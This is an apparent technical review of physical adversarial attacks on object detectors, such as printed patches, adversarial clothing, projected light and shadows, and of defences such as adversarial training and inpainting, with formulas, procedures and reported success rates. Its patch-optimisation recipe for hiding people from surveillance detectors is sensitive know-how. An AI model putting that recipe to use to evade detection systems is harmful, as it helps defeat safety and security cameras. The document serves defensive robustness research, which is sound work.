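# Adversarial training and inpainting as defences of object detectors against physical attacks

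## Physical attacks on object detectors and how a defence is scored

An object detector is a model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class name and a confidence score. Surveillance systems use detectors to find people, and self-driving cars use them to find pedestrians, vehicles and road signs. Both uses give someone a reason to fool the detector. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, showed that a person in plain view can go undetected by holding a printed square of about 40 by 40 cm in front of the body. The print is an adversarial patch, which is a pattern confined to a small region and optimised to make a model err. The attack is physical because the attacker alters the scene rather than the image file.

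There are two families of defence against physical attacks. Adversarial training trains the detector on attacked images, which are regenerated against the model as its weights change. The defence is then part of the weights, and the detector runs on unmodified camera images. Purification changes the image and leaves the detector as it is. It first produces a mask, which is a map of the suspect pixels, then blanks those pixels or repaints them from their surroundings (inpainting). The detector then runs on the repaired image.

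How well either one works depends on what the attacker may do and on what counts as a success, and papers differ on both.

### What a detector outputs

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) writes a box as $(x_{min}, y_{min}, x_{max}, y_{max}, \ell, c)$, where the first four values are coordinates, $\ell$ is a class label and $c$ is a confidence between 0 and 1. The detector returns only boxes whose confidence exceeds a threshold, typically around 0.5.

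The detector produces that short list by filtering a much longer one. YOLOv2, the detector that Thys and colleagues attacked, divides the image into cells of 32 by 32 pixels and makes five predictions per cell, so an image of 416 by 416 pixels yields 845 candidate boxes. Each candidate has a position, a size, a score for every class, and an "objectness" score, which is the probability that the box contains any object. Post-processing drops the low-scoring candidates. Non-maximum suppression then deletes boxes that largely overlap a higher-scoring one.

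A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object. It has to lower the score of every candidate on that object below the threshold, so that the filter removes them all. An appearing attack raises the score of a candidate where no such object exists.

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest early test of appearing attacks. The researchers printed 60 patches, each optimised to make one of three detectors report a chosen object such as an apple or a person, and sent 20 volunteers to photograph them in public places. When the researchers pasted the patches made for Faster R-CNN into digital images, that detector reported the chosen object in 50% of cases, compared with 17% on the photographs. The rates for reporting any false object on the patch were 89% and 43%. Size may explain part of the drop, since the researchers pasted the patches at scales of 5 to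 25% of the image, while in the photographs a patch filled about 2% of the pixels.

### The patch objective

Most patch attacks solve some version of one optimisation problem:

$$p^{*}=\arg\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[S(f(A(x,p,t)))\big]+\beta L_{tv}(p)+\alpha L_{nps}(p)$$

$p$ is the patch, $x$ a training image, $t$ a random transformation, and $A$ the operation that transforms the patch and pastes it into the image. The detector is $f$, and $S$ is the detection score that the attacker wants to lower. Thys and colleagues set the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which balance the other two terms, by trial.

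Their procedure starts with a patch of random pixels. The target detector first draws boxes around the people in a set of images. The program pastes the current patch at a fixed position relative to each box, with a new random transformation each time, and runs the detector again. It then backpropagates the loss through the frozen detector to get the gradient for the patch's pixels, and adjusts them. Because the detector supplies the boxes, the attacker needs no labelled data and can use footage from the place where the attack will happen.

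The attack's strength depends on the choice of $S$. At a confidence threshold of 0.4, a patch that minimised the objectness score cut recall, the share of people found, from 100% to 26%. The starting recall is 100% by construction because the detector's own output served as the ground truth. Minimising the score for the class "person" cut recall only to 78%, compared with 87% for a patch of random noise. A patch that lowers the class score tends to make the detector assign the person to another class, and one patch that targeted both scores together looked like a teddy bear.

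Later attacks add loss terms that target other stages of the detector. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, argue that when an attack targets only the confidence score, post-processing can still recover the person if the box coordinates are accurate. Their loss therefore also penalises overlap with the true box, and overlap among the top-scoring boxes to disturb non-maximum suppression.

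Averaging over $t$ lets the attack work in the physical world. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced this method, called expectation over transformation, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. A pattern optimised for one image usually stops working when the viewpoint or the light changes, so they optimised the average result over random rotations, scalings, shifts, brightness changes and noise. Against image classifiers, their attack produced the intended wrong label in 96.4% of random views on average. A classifier labelled their 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Thys and colleagues used rotations of up to 20 degrees each way, along with random scale, noise, brightness and contrast.

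The wider the range of transformations an attack must work under, the more it has to change the object, so a printed patch is usually conspicuous. Braunegg and colleagues suggested that physical attacks may therefore be easier to detect than digital ones, and purification depends on a similar assumption.

The second term is total variation, which grows with the difference between neighbouring pixels:

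$$L_{tv}(p)=\sum_{k}\sqrt{(\Delta_h p_k)^2+(\Delta_v p_k)^2}$$

Here $k$ runs over the pixels of the patch, and $\Delta_h p_k$ and $\Delta_v p_k$ are the differences in value between pixel $k$ and its neighbours, the next pixel across and the next pixel down respectively. Without this term the optimiser tends towards noise that varies from one pixel to the next, which a camera cannot resolve from any distance. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) gives an example from aerial photography in which a decal two metres wide and 256 dots across is seen at 5.6 cm per image pixel. About seven dots fit across the width of each image pixel, and the sensor averages them away.

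The third term is the non-printability score. It adds up, over all pixels, the distance to the nearest colour in a set $C$ that a printer can reproduce:

$$L_{nps}(p)=\sum_{i,j}\min_{c\in C}|p_{i,j}-c|$$

Screens can show colours that printers cannot reproduce, so a patch that relies on those colours changes when printed. Shrestha and colleagues measured one printer's range from a chart of 216 colours and found that restricting the attack to this range during optimisation did not consistently weaken it. Compared with a generic colour set, the measured range made the attack weaker on two of four detectors but stronger on three of six models that label images pixel by pixel. Their test with printed decals detected no effect on the models, but it could only put an upper bound of 0.133 on the success rate, so it does not rule out the 0.121 seen in simulation.

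### Patches, clothing, shadows and light

For purification, it matters most whether an attack has an edge along which it could be cut out. A patch or sticker has such an edge, and it is flat and compact, so most of the object is still there to detect once a mask covers it. A naturalistic patch, which the attacker constrains to look like an ordinary picture such as a dog, also has an edge but has less of the odd texture that would make it easier to spot.

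An adversarial texture covers most of an object's surface. A single patch on clothing is less effective when the wearer turns, because the camera captures only a bent fragment of it. To address this, Hu, Huang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, generated a repeating pattern in which every local piece works as an attack, and had it made into T-shirts, skirts and dresses. The pattern has no outline other than the garment's, and masking the garment also removes much of the person. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) uses such clothing to test defences.

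An attack with projected light leaves no object behind. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) projected light onto a stop sign, which then went undetected in over 99% of camera frames under favourable light. The projection can cover the whole sign, and more than 95% of the time it got past SentiNet, a defence that looks for a small region with outsized influence on the output. Adversarial training stopped most of these attacks, with some loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Daylight is the attacker's main obstacle. A 2,000-lumen projector works well in an office at 500 lux, but its projection is barely visible on a sunny day at 18,000 lux.

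Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, darkened a triangle on images of traffic signs and searched for the corner positions that most disrupted the model's predictions. The attack succeeded on 98% of the signs in one test set and 90% in another, using an average of about 91 and 127 queries respectively (a query is one run of the model on one input). The models were classifiers that receive a cropped sign, so these success rates do not apply directly to detectors. Such an attack is hard for a defence to identify by the shadow's edge alone, because harmless shadows on the road have edges too.

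### How strong current attacks are

*AdvReal* (2025) optimises one patch jointly on photographs of people with the patch pasted on and on rendered 3D figures wearing it, with simulated folds in their clothes and lighting matched to the background. It also randomly perturbs the detector's internal layers during optimisation to keep the patch from overfitting to one model. *AdvReal* optimises the patch on YOLOv2 and tests it on newer detectors, which makes it a transfer attack. On YOLOv12, released in 2025, the patch succeeded in 70.13% of cases, compared with 21.65% for the older attack T-SEA, 4.11% for a naturalistic patch and 2.60% for plain white clothing.

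The abstract describes the 70.13% as a physical result, but it comes from the digital experiments. The physical tests, with printed shirts and trousers, used YOLOv5. At four metres, the pattern made on YOLOv2 hid its wearer in 97% of photographs in good light and 34% in poor light. A pattern made on Faster R-CNN reached 92% in good light and 100% in poor light. Each pattern had 111 photographs spread over three distances, so small differences mean little, but the fall from 97% to 34% is far too large to be noise.

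*VFACamou* (2026), a camouflage texture for attacking person detectors, has success rates of 93% on Faster R-CNN, 66% on YOLOv8 and 56% on YOLOv9, so newer detectors are still vulnerable.

### Scoring a detector under attack

Detectors are usually scored by average precision. A predicted box counts as a true positive if it has the right class and overlaps a true box sufficiently. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. AP50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) describes average precision as the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted by varying the confidence threshold.

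Suppose the test images hold four people and the detector returns five boxes:

| Confidence | IoU with a person | Counts as | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.82 | true positive | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | true positive | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.35 | false positive | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.64 | true positive | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | false positive | 0.60 | 0.75 |

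The precision used at each recall is the highest precision at that recall or any higher one. Here it is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, 0.75 from there up to a recall of 0.75, and zero beyond, because the detector never finds the fourth person. AP50 is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. *DART* (2024) follows the COCO dataset's convention of sampling the curve at 101 evenly spaced points, which also gives 0.69 here.

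If the second person puts on a patch that lowers the confidence of that box from 0.90 to 0.20, AP50 falls only to 0.57, because its sweep over confidence thresholds goes low enough to include the box. But a camera system with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would miss the person.

Attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked images on which the attack achieves its goal, captures that loss, but it depends on the thresholds used to define success, so rates from two papers are comparable only if their thresholds match. *AdvReal* counts a success when the box has an IoU below 0.5 with the true one or a confidence below 0.5. By that rule, its attack succeeded against YOLOv2 in 87% of cases in one test. With the IoU threshold at 0.1, the rate was 45%, so in about four in ten cases the detector still put a confident but badly placed box partly over the person. With the threshold at 0.9, even plain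 white clothing counts as a successful attack 71% of the time.

A control is just as necessary. Shrestha and colleagues scored every decal against another decal of the same size and found that most of the raw success against detectors came from simply having an object applied.

Scoring a defence also requires, at a minimum, its clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on images without an attack. A purifier that blanks half of every picture would remove most patches but be useless. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, a benchmark of eleven defences, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) use AP and ASR as their core measures and also record running time. They advise against judging a defence by how accurately it locates the patch, since the best locator in their tests was not the best defence.

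### What to settle before choosing a defence

Each of these scores holds for a particular attacker, so a defender has to decide which attacker to plan for. Four points matter most in that decision.

- How much of the image the attacker may change. Xiang and colleagues consider, among others, square patches of 1% or 2% of the pixels, and exclude any patch that hides the whole object, since no detector could find it then. The share also depends on distance. In the physical tests by Zheng and colleagues, attacks weakened as the camera moved back towards nine metres.
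- How many patches there may be. Xiang and colleagues design mainly for one. The printed outfit in *AdvReal* carries fourteen, six on the top and eight on the trousers.
- Where the patch may sit: over the object, close to it or far away. Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025), in *Fool the Stoplight*, placed printed patches underneath traffic lights and made detectors label red lights as green. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes a patch that can lie anywhere in the image and make the detector miss every object in it. A defence that searches only inside the boxes of detected people would overlook both.
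- What the attacker knows and can reach. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can compute gradients through it, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs and must either spend queries or transfer an attack from another model. Knowledge of the defence is a separate matter. An attacker may have the detector's weights and be unaware that a purifier stands in front of it; one who does know, and optimises against both together, mounts an adaptive attack. Xiang and colleagues offer a certified defence, meaning one with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed, and for the objects it certifies the proof covers an attacker with perfect knowledge of the defence. Most defences have no such proof, and a score against attackers unaware of the defence is then only an upper estimate of its strength.

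## Adversarial training with synthetic patches: the procedure and where to place the patch

Adversarial training runs an attack with full access to the model's weights during training. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, and most of the early evidence on patches also comes from classifiers.

### Two nested problems

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small, where the loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's output is. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let an attacker change every image before the model sees it:

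$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ a change to the pixels, and $S$ the set of changes the attacker can make. The inner problem is to find the change in $S$ that raises the loss most, with the weights fixed. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. If training made the loss small for every change in $S$, no attack within $S$ could succeed. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so in practice training uses an approximate search, which does not give this guarantee.

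The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry and colleagues used it with an L-infinity bound, which limits how much any single pixel may change. The search starts from a random change within the bound and repeats one update:

$$\delta^{(i+1)}=\Pi_S\big(\delta^{(i)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta,\,x+\delta^{(i)},\,y))\big)$$

The gradient shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss. The update moves every pixel by the same step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi_S$ brings any pixel that has gone past the bound back within it. The method is called projected gradient descent, although the attacker uses it to increase the loss. Each update takes one forward pass, which runs the model and computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient.

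Mądry and colleagues tested this search by restarting it from 100,000 random points on a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which led them to conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better.

The outer step is ordinary training on the attacked image. The program treats the change it has found as a constant, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and updates the weights. It then attacks the next image using the updated model.

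### From the whole image to a patch

A small change to every pixel is not something an attacker can print and stick on a sign. To turn whole-image training into patch training, a mask $M$ confines the change to one region. It holds 1 for pixels inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, write the objective for a detector $f_\theta$ as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\odot M\|_\infty\le\beta} L_d\big(f_\theta(x+\delta\odot M),\,y\big)\Big]$$

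where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, $y$ now includes the true boxes, and $L_d$ is the detector's training loss, which covers box positions as well as classes. The bound changes along with the region. Whole-image training typically allows a change of 4/255 of the brightness range, which is barely visible. A printed patch has no need to be subtle, so $\beta$ can be as large as 1, and a pixel inside the mask can then take any value.

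One training step runs as follows:

1. Choose a position for the mask and fill the patch with random values.
2. Paste the patch into the image, run the model and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate to the pixels and keep the sign of the gradient inside the mask only.
4. Move each patch pixel by the step size and clip the result to the valid range. With brightness from 0 to 1 and a step of 0.05, a pixel at 0.97 that should get brighter ends at 1.00.
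5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually 5 to 50 times.
6. Update the weights on a batch that contains attacked images, often together with an equal number of clean ones.

This loop makes each patch for one image and for the detector as it is at that point in training. An attacker's patch is normally universal, meaning the same print has to work in many scenes, and takes far longer to make. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, needed 49.4 hours on one graphics card to optimise a single patch against the detector YOLOv5.

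Adversarial training has to regenerate its patches as the detector's weights change, because training on a fixed set of universal patches gives almost no protection against new ones. Lee and colleagues generated 50 such patches with a faster method of their own and pasted them onto half of the training images. Clean accuracy barely changed (AP50 went from 0.658 to 0.655), and the attack success rate of the same 50 patches fell from 0.621 to 0.162. The detector had also learned to cope with random noise in place of the patches. But when they ran the attack again on the retrained detector, the new patches succeeded at a rate of 0.588.

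Gradients work well for optimising the content of the patch. They are much less useful for choosing its location, because moving the mask replaces one set of pixels with another, and the gradient describes only small changes in pixel values. Three groups working mainly on classifiers found different ways to get around this limitation.

### Search with a grey rectangle, then optimise

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, first tested whether whole-image adversarial training protects against physical attacks. They used digital versions of two known attacks: printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition and stickers that disguise a stop sign. Under the strongest sticker attack, an undefended classifier recognised 25% of stop signs, and the best classifier from whole-image training recognised 42.5%.

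Their alternative, Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA), trains on rectangles of fixed size that can be anywhere in the image. Running PGD at every possible position would take too long, so they first slide a plain grey rectangle across the image in steps of a few pixels and record the loss at each position. They then run PGD only at the position with the highest loss to optimise the rectangle's pattern. This assumes that the best position for a grey rectangle is also a good one for an optimised rectangle.

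Even the grey search is slow because it takes up to about 2,000 forward passes for a 224-by-224-pixel face image. A faster version computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the clean image once and adds up its squared values inside each candidate rectangle. It then runs a forward pass only for the 10 to 30 highest-scoring positions.

DOA raised accuracy under the strongest sticker attack to 90.5% with the full search and 84% with the faster search. That test used 40 stop signs, so the two results differ by fewer than three signs. Accuracy on clean images of all sign types fell from 98.7% to 92.5% with the full search and 95.8% with the faster one.

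The researchers also tested square patches of increasing size on a ten-person face recogniser. The training rectangles covered about 10% of the image, and the figures are accuracy in per cent:

| Patch area in the test | Undefended | DOA, 100×50 rectangle | DOA, 70×70 rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| no patch | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| 5% | 80.7 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| 10% | 41.2 | 97.8 | 97.3 |
| 15% | 19.4 | 97.2 | 96.5 |
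| 20% | 9.8 | 81.2 | 63.2 |
| 25% | 5.8 | 24.2 | 44.1 |

Protection extends to patches somewhat larger than those used in training and collapses beyond that. Anyone buying or building a patch-trained model should know what patch size it was trained on.

### Move the patch while optimising it

In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) search for the patch's position and content together. After each PGD update, they test shifting the patch by two pixels. The full version tests all four directions, which takes four extra forward passes, and makes the move that raises the loss most. The faster version tests one random direction. If no tested move raises the loss, the patch stays where it is.

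They tested on CIFAR10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes, and on German traffic signs at the same size. The patch measured 8 by 8 pixels, and they kept it out of the central 10 by 10 pixels so that it would not hide the object. An image counted as robust only if the classifier survived all 33 attempts against it. The attack in this table searches all four directions, and the figures are again accuracy in per cent:

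| Patches used in training | CIFAR10, clean | CIFAR10, attacked | Signs, clean | Signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 0.0 | 97.3 | 1.2 |
| Random pixels, random position | 90.9 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 20.1 |
| Optimised, fixed position | 89.9 | 14.9 | 97.9 | 6.1 |
| Optimised, random position | 90.9 | 36.7 | 97.9 | 83.6 |
| Optimised, one direction tested | 91.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 89.6 |
| Optimised, four directions tested | 91.2 | 54.9 | 97.3 | 89.4 |

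Training on images covered with random noise, a common way to prepare a model for partly hidden objects, gives almost no protection against patches on CIFAR10. On traffic signs, training with optimised patches in one fixed corner protects less than training with random noise in random places. Clean accuracy hardly changes in any row, which is unusual for adversarial training. Rao and colleagues suggest that images with patches are so unlike clean images that learning from them does not interfere with learning from clean ones. Wu and colleagues did measure a drop in clean accuracy on traffic signs, so this does not always hold.

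The benefit of the position search is less clear than the table suggests, because the search also uses more computation. When Rao and colleagues gave each method 50 forward passes per attack, random placement had the best result on CIFAR10, with 64.3% accuracy under attack compared with 43.5% for the four-direction search. It also beat the 54.9% in the table, which took 125 passes. On traffic signs, the one-direction search stayed ahead, with 89.6% compared with 80.0% for random placement. So the position has to vary, but when computation is limited, it may be better to use it for more PGD steps than for finding the worst position.

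The same experiments show that a weak test can easily make a defence look strong. The CIFAR10 model trained with random placement misclassified 16.8% of images under a 50-step attack and 57.2% under a 1,000-step attack. Increasing the number of restarts from 3 to 30 also raised the error from 18.1% to 33.0%. The tight clustering that Mądry and colleagues saw for small whole-image changes evidently does not carry over to patches, so an evaluation needs many more attack steps than the training used.

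### Keep a stock of patches and update it

Both of these methods fit each patch to a single image. In *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) wanted to train against universal patches without spending hours on each one. They reasoned that one training step changes the weights only slightly, so a patch that worked before the step is a good starting point for the next attack.

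Their method keeps a stock of starting patches, 1,000 in the main experiment. For each training image the program draws five patches at random, pastes each one at a random position, and picks the one with the highest loss. Five steps of signed gradient updates turn this starting patch $\Xi$ into a stronger patch $\xi$, and the model trains on the image with $\xi$ in it. The starting patch then moves a quarter of the way towards the result:

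$$\Xi\leftarrow(1-\sigma)\,\Xi+\sigma\,\xi,\qquad \sigma=0.25$$

Over many images, each starting patch becomes effective across scenes. Every patch has its own target class and step size so that the stored patches do not converge on a single pattern. The only search for the worst position is the choice among the five random placements.

The main test used Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 by 64 pixel images, with a patch covering 14% of each image. The researchers ran four kinds of attack, each with many settings, and reported the lowest accuracy. Standard training gave 55% accuracy on clean images and 2% under attack, while meta adversarial training gave 59% and 53%. An older method that updates one universal patch alongside the model reached 41% against attacks that start from random noise, but only 9% against attacks that start from a piece of a real photograph. Meta adversarial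 training has a similar weakness if its own stock of patches starts from noise, and its lowest accuracy then drops to 23%.

Metzen and colleagues also trained a detector, YOLOv3, to find traffic lights. A patch covering 0.45% of the image cut the standard detector's mean average precision from 0.41 to 0.09, mostly by making it report lights that were not there. After meta adversarial training with a stock of ten patches drawn from real images, mean average precision was 0.38 under attack and stayed at 0.41 on clean images. The patch never overlapped a traffic light, so the experiment did not test patches that someone wears or sticks onto the object.

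### The cost on a detector

A classifier's training image usually has one object, but a street scene may have dozens, and each could carry a patch. In an appendix, Li and colleagues estimate how many forward and backward passes each method would need for one update if a trainer applied it to every object in turn. Here $n$ is the number of objects, $k$ the number of PGD steps, $t$ the number of candidate positions and $p$ the number of candidate patches. The last column uses the example values $n=5$, $k=10$, $t=4$ and $p=4$.

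| Method | Passes per update | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | $n\cdot k\cdot(1+t)$ | 5 × 10 × 5 = 250 |
| Wu and colleagues | $n\cdot(t+k)$ | 5 × 14 = 70 |
| Metzen and colleagues | $n\cdot(p+1)$ | 5 × 5 = 25 |

The first method takes the most computation because it tests new positions after every PGD step, so $k$ and $t$ are multiplied. The grey-rectangle search runs only once, before PGD begins, so $k$ and $t$ are added. If training time grows in proportion to the number of passes, a detector that takes two days to train at one pass per update would take 500 days at 250 passes, 140 days at 70 and 50 days at 25. These training times explain why researchers applied the methods almost entirely to classifiers, and why Li and colleagues designed theirs to need a single pass however many objects are in the image.

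The example underestimates the number of passes that some methods need. For traffic signs, Wu and colleagues used 10 candidate positions and 30 PGD steps even in their faster version, which makes 200 passes for five objects. The four-direction search of Rao and colleagues needs 625 passes with the 25 steps they used in training.

In another respect, the formulas overestimate the computation, because the factor $n$ assumes that the trainer attacks one object at a time. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel in the image, so patches on several objects can share it. Metzen and colleagues also count the computation for their own method differently, as one pass per gradient step, one for the weight update, and a forward pass for each patch they compare. They trained their traffic-light detector with three gradient steps, one patch per image and no comparison, so each update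 took four passes. The main obstacle was therefore the search for a separate worst position on each object, and a trainer can avoid most of it by using random positions.

### From synthetic patches to printed ones

None of the three methods simulated a printer or a camera, but they can still be expected to protect against printed patches because a digital attacker has more freedom than a physical one. A digital patch avoids the losses from printing and photography, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, trace to the printer, paper, camera and surroundings. If the set $S$ used in training contains every image that a printed patch could produce, the worst digital patch is at least as harmful as the worst printed one. Wu and colleagues therefore treat their digital results as a lower limit on robustness to real attacks, and Li and colleagues use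 the same argument to justify testing in software.

The argument fails when the real attack lies outside $S$. A patch may be much larger than those used in training, as in the face recognition test, or in a location that training didn't cover. For example, a sticker in the middle of a traffic sign is outside the set that Rao and colleagues used. Adversarial clothing covers far more of the person than any training patch. When Li and colleagues trained a detector on small square patches alone, its AP50 against two such garments was 1.6% and 0.8%.

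Conditions around the patch also matter. The mask leaves the rest of the image unchanged, so $S$ contains no dim or blurred scenes unless the trainer adds them. Poor light can weaken the detector as well as the patch. One of the printed *AdvReal* outfits hid its wearer from the detector more often in poor light than in good light.

A trainer can bring $S$ closer to reality by rendering the patch realistically before pasting it. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built *REAP*, a benchmark of 14,651 real traffic signs, to support this kind of rendering. For each sign, they estimated the perspective from its outline and the lighting from its pixel values. The program warps a patch to match the sign's perspective, then matches the lighting by changing the patch's pixels $P$ to $aP+b$, where $a$ sets the contrast and $b$ the brightness. Both operations are differentiable, so they can run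 inside the PGD loop.

On this benchmark, existing attacks failed on most images, and adversarial training stopped them almost completely with a minor loss of accuracy on clean images. An attack's success in a simpler simulation was a poor predictor of its success on the realistic signs, and lighting and patch position made the most difference. This is compatible with the argument from greater freedom, which gives an upper limit on how effective a printed patch can be but doesn't predict how far below that limit a particular patch will fall. A defence's good score in a simple simulation is therefore some reassurance, but a poor score may exaggerate the danger.

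Few studies have directly tested adversarially trained detectors against printed attacks. Li and colleagues ran their adversarially trained detector on four videos of people in adversarial clothing, and it detected the wearers in most frames. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches under varied light, distance and angle, and found that defences that did well in digital tests generally did well on the photographs. However, they describe results only for purifiers, one of which lost its lead because it mistook people for patches.

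## Adversarially training an object detector: methods, results and cost in clean accuracy

Li and colleagues' PBCAT (patch-based composite adversarial training) adds patches to AdvOD, an earlier method that trains detectors on whole-image noise. PBCAT avoids the separate position search on every object that makes the classifier methods slow on a detector.

### AdvOD: starting from a robust backbone

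A detector has a backbone, which turns pixels into features such as edges and textures, and detection modules, which turn the features into boxes. Developers usually take a backbone already trained to classify the million or so photographs in ImageNet, attach the detection modules, and train the whole detector on a smaller set of images with labelled boxes.

Earlier attempts at adversarially training detectors started from an ordinary backbone and attacked the model only in the second stage. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, started from a backbone that had already gone through adversarial training on ImageNet. They compared the two approaches on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 classes of object, using the detector Faster R-CNN. The attack in this table changes each pixel by up to 8/255 to raise the classification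 loss, and the figures are AP50 in per cent:

| Training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Adversarial, robust backbone (AdvOD) | 69.7 | 32.2 |

The robust backbone raises accuracy on both clean and attacked images. AdvOD uses a tenth of the usual learning rate for the backbone to preserve its robustness while the rest of the detector trains. At the full rate, AP50 was 54.2% on clean images and 21.2% under attack, hardly better than an ordinary backbone with the same optimiser (54.2% and 20.0%).

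Li, Chen and Hu also retested three earlier defences with a stronger attack. Previous tests had used PGD steps as large as the whole perturbation bound. Li, Chen and Hu cut the step to a quarter of the bound and ran 20 steps. Under this attack, the AP50 of one defence, AARD, was 0.7%, compared with the 41.5% reported earlier. The same kind of detector scored 1.3% with no defence.

Full PGD training is slow because it needs several passes to build the attack before it updates the weights once. But a single backward pass can supply gradients for both the weights and the pixels. AdvOD uses both, following free adversarial training. It runs each batch of images four times, updating the weights and the attack together after each pass. To keep the total computation the same, it goes through the dataset a quarter as many times. On PASCAL VOC, this did as well as full PGD with ten steps, which needed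 a training schedule ten times as long.

### How PBCAT attacks a training image

PBCAT assumes that any object may carry a patch. It adds a patch to each labelled box with a probability of one half, so the detector also trains on objects without one. It draws the patch's centre from a normal distribution around the middle of the box.

Attackers usually put the patch at a fixed place relative to the object, but doing so in training would give away the answer. If the patch were always in the middle of the box, the detector could learn to centre its box on the patch, and would then go wrong when the patch was elsewhere or absent. Random placement removes this clue. The patch's size still reveals something about the box, because its side $s$ is a fixed multiple of the box's diagonal:

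$$s=\lambda\sqrt{w^2+h^2},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sqrt{2}}{5}\approx 0.283$$

Here $w$ and $h$ are the width and height of the box. For a standing person in a box 60 pixels wide and 160 pixels high, the diagonal is about 171 pixels, so the patch is a square with sides of about 48 pixels. Its area is about 2,340 pixels, or 24% of the box's 9,600. In general, the patch covers a fraction $0.08\,(w/h+h/w)$ of the box, which is 16% for a square box and rises as the box gets narrower.

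The program then divides the square into an eight-by-eight grid of 64 sub-patches, each about 6 pixels wide in this example. The backward pass has already supplied the gradient at every pixel, so the program averages the size of the gradient within each sub-patch and keeps the 32 with the highest averages. The patch now covers about 12% of the person's box, in the parts of the square where changing the pixels affects the loss most. This replaces the position searches of Rao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues with almost no extra computation, but it only chooses among places inside a randomly placed square.

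The last ingredient is noise over the whole image, with an L-infinity bound of 4/255. The attacked image is

$$x_{adv}=x+\delta_p\odot M+\delta_g$$

where $\delta_p$ is the patch, $M$ is 1 in the sub-patches that the program kept and 0 elsewhere, and $\delta_g$ is the noise. Li and colleagues added the noise with adversarial clothing in mind. A training patch as large as a garment would hide the person, whereas faint noise reaches every part of the person and leaves them visible.

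The patch is also fainter than a real one. PBCAT limits the change at each patch pixel to 64/255, a quarter of the brightness range, while a printed patch can replace the pixel entirely.

Training then repeats these steps:

1. Add the current patches and noise to a batch of images, run the detector, and backpropagate the loss once to get gradients for the weights and the pixels.
2. Update the weights.
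3. Move each noise value by 4/255 and each patch value by 8/255 in the direction that raises the loss, then clip them to their limits.
4. Use the pixel gradients to choose the sub-patches for the next pass.
5. Return to step 1 with the same images, for eight passes in all, and then take the next batch.

A patch pixel that starts at zero and always moves in the same direction reaches its limit after eight passes. The attack is always one weight update behind the detector, because its gradient was computed on the detector before step 2.

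Training Faster R-CNN on eight NVIDIA 3090 graphics cards took 44 hours with PBCAT and 34 hours with AdvOD. FCOS, a single-stage detector, took 38 hours with PBCAT and 26 with AdvOD, and DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, took 48 and 32. Li and colleagues attribute most of the extra time to choosing the sub-patches, which runs on the CPU. These times exclude adversarially pre-training the backbone on ImageNet, which takes three to four times as long as ordinary training, but robust versions of common backbones such as ResNet-50 are publicly available.

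This shortcut is not available for YOLO detectors, because their backbones are custom designs. Li and colleagues left YOLO out of their experiments because they knew of no robust backbone for it. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applied the AdvOD recipe to YOLOv8, but replaced the original backbone with a ResNet-50 because the original gave a severe trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

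### Results against adaptive attacks

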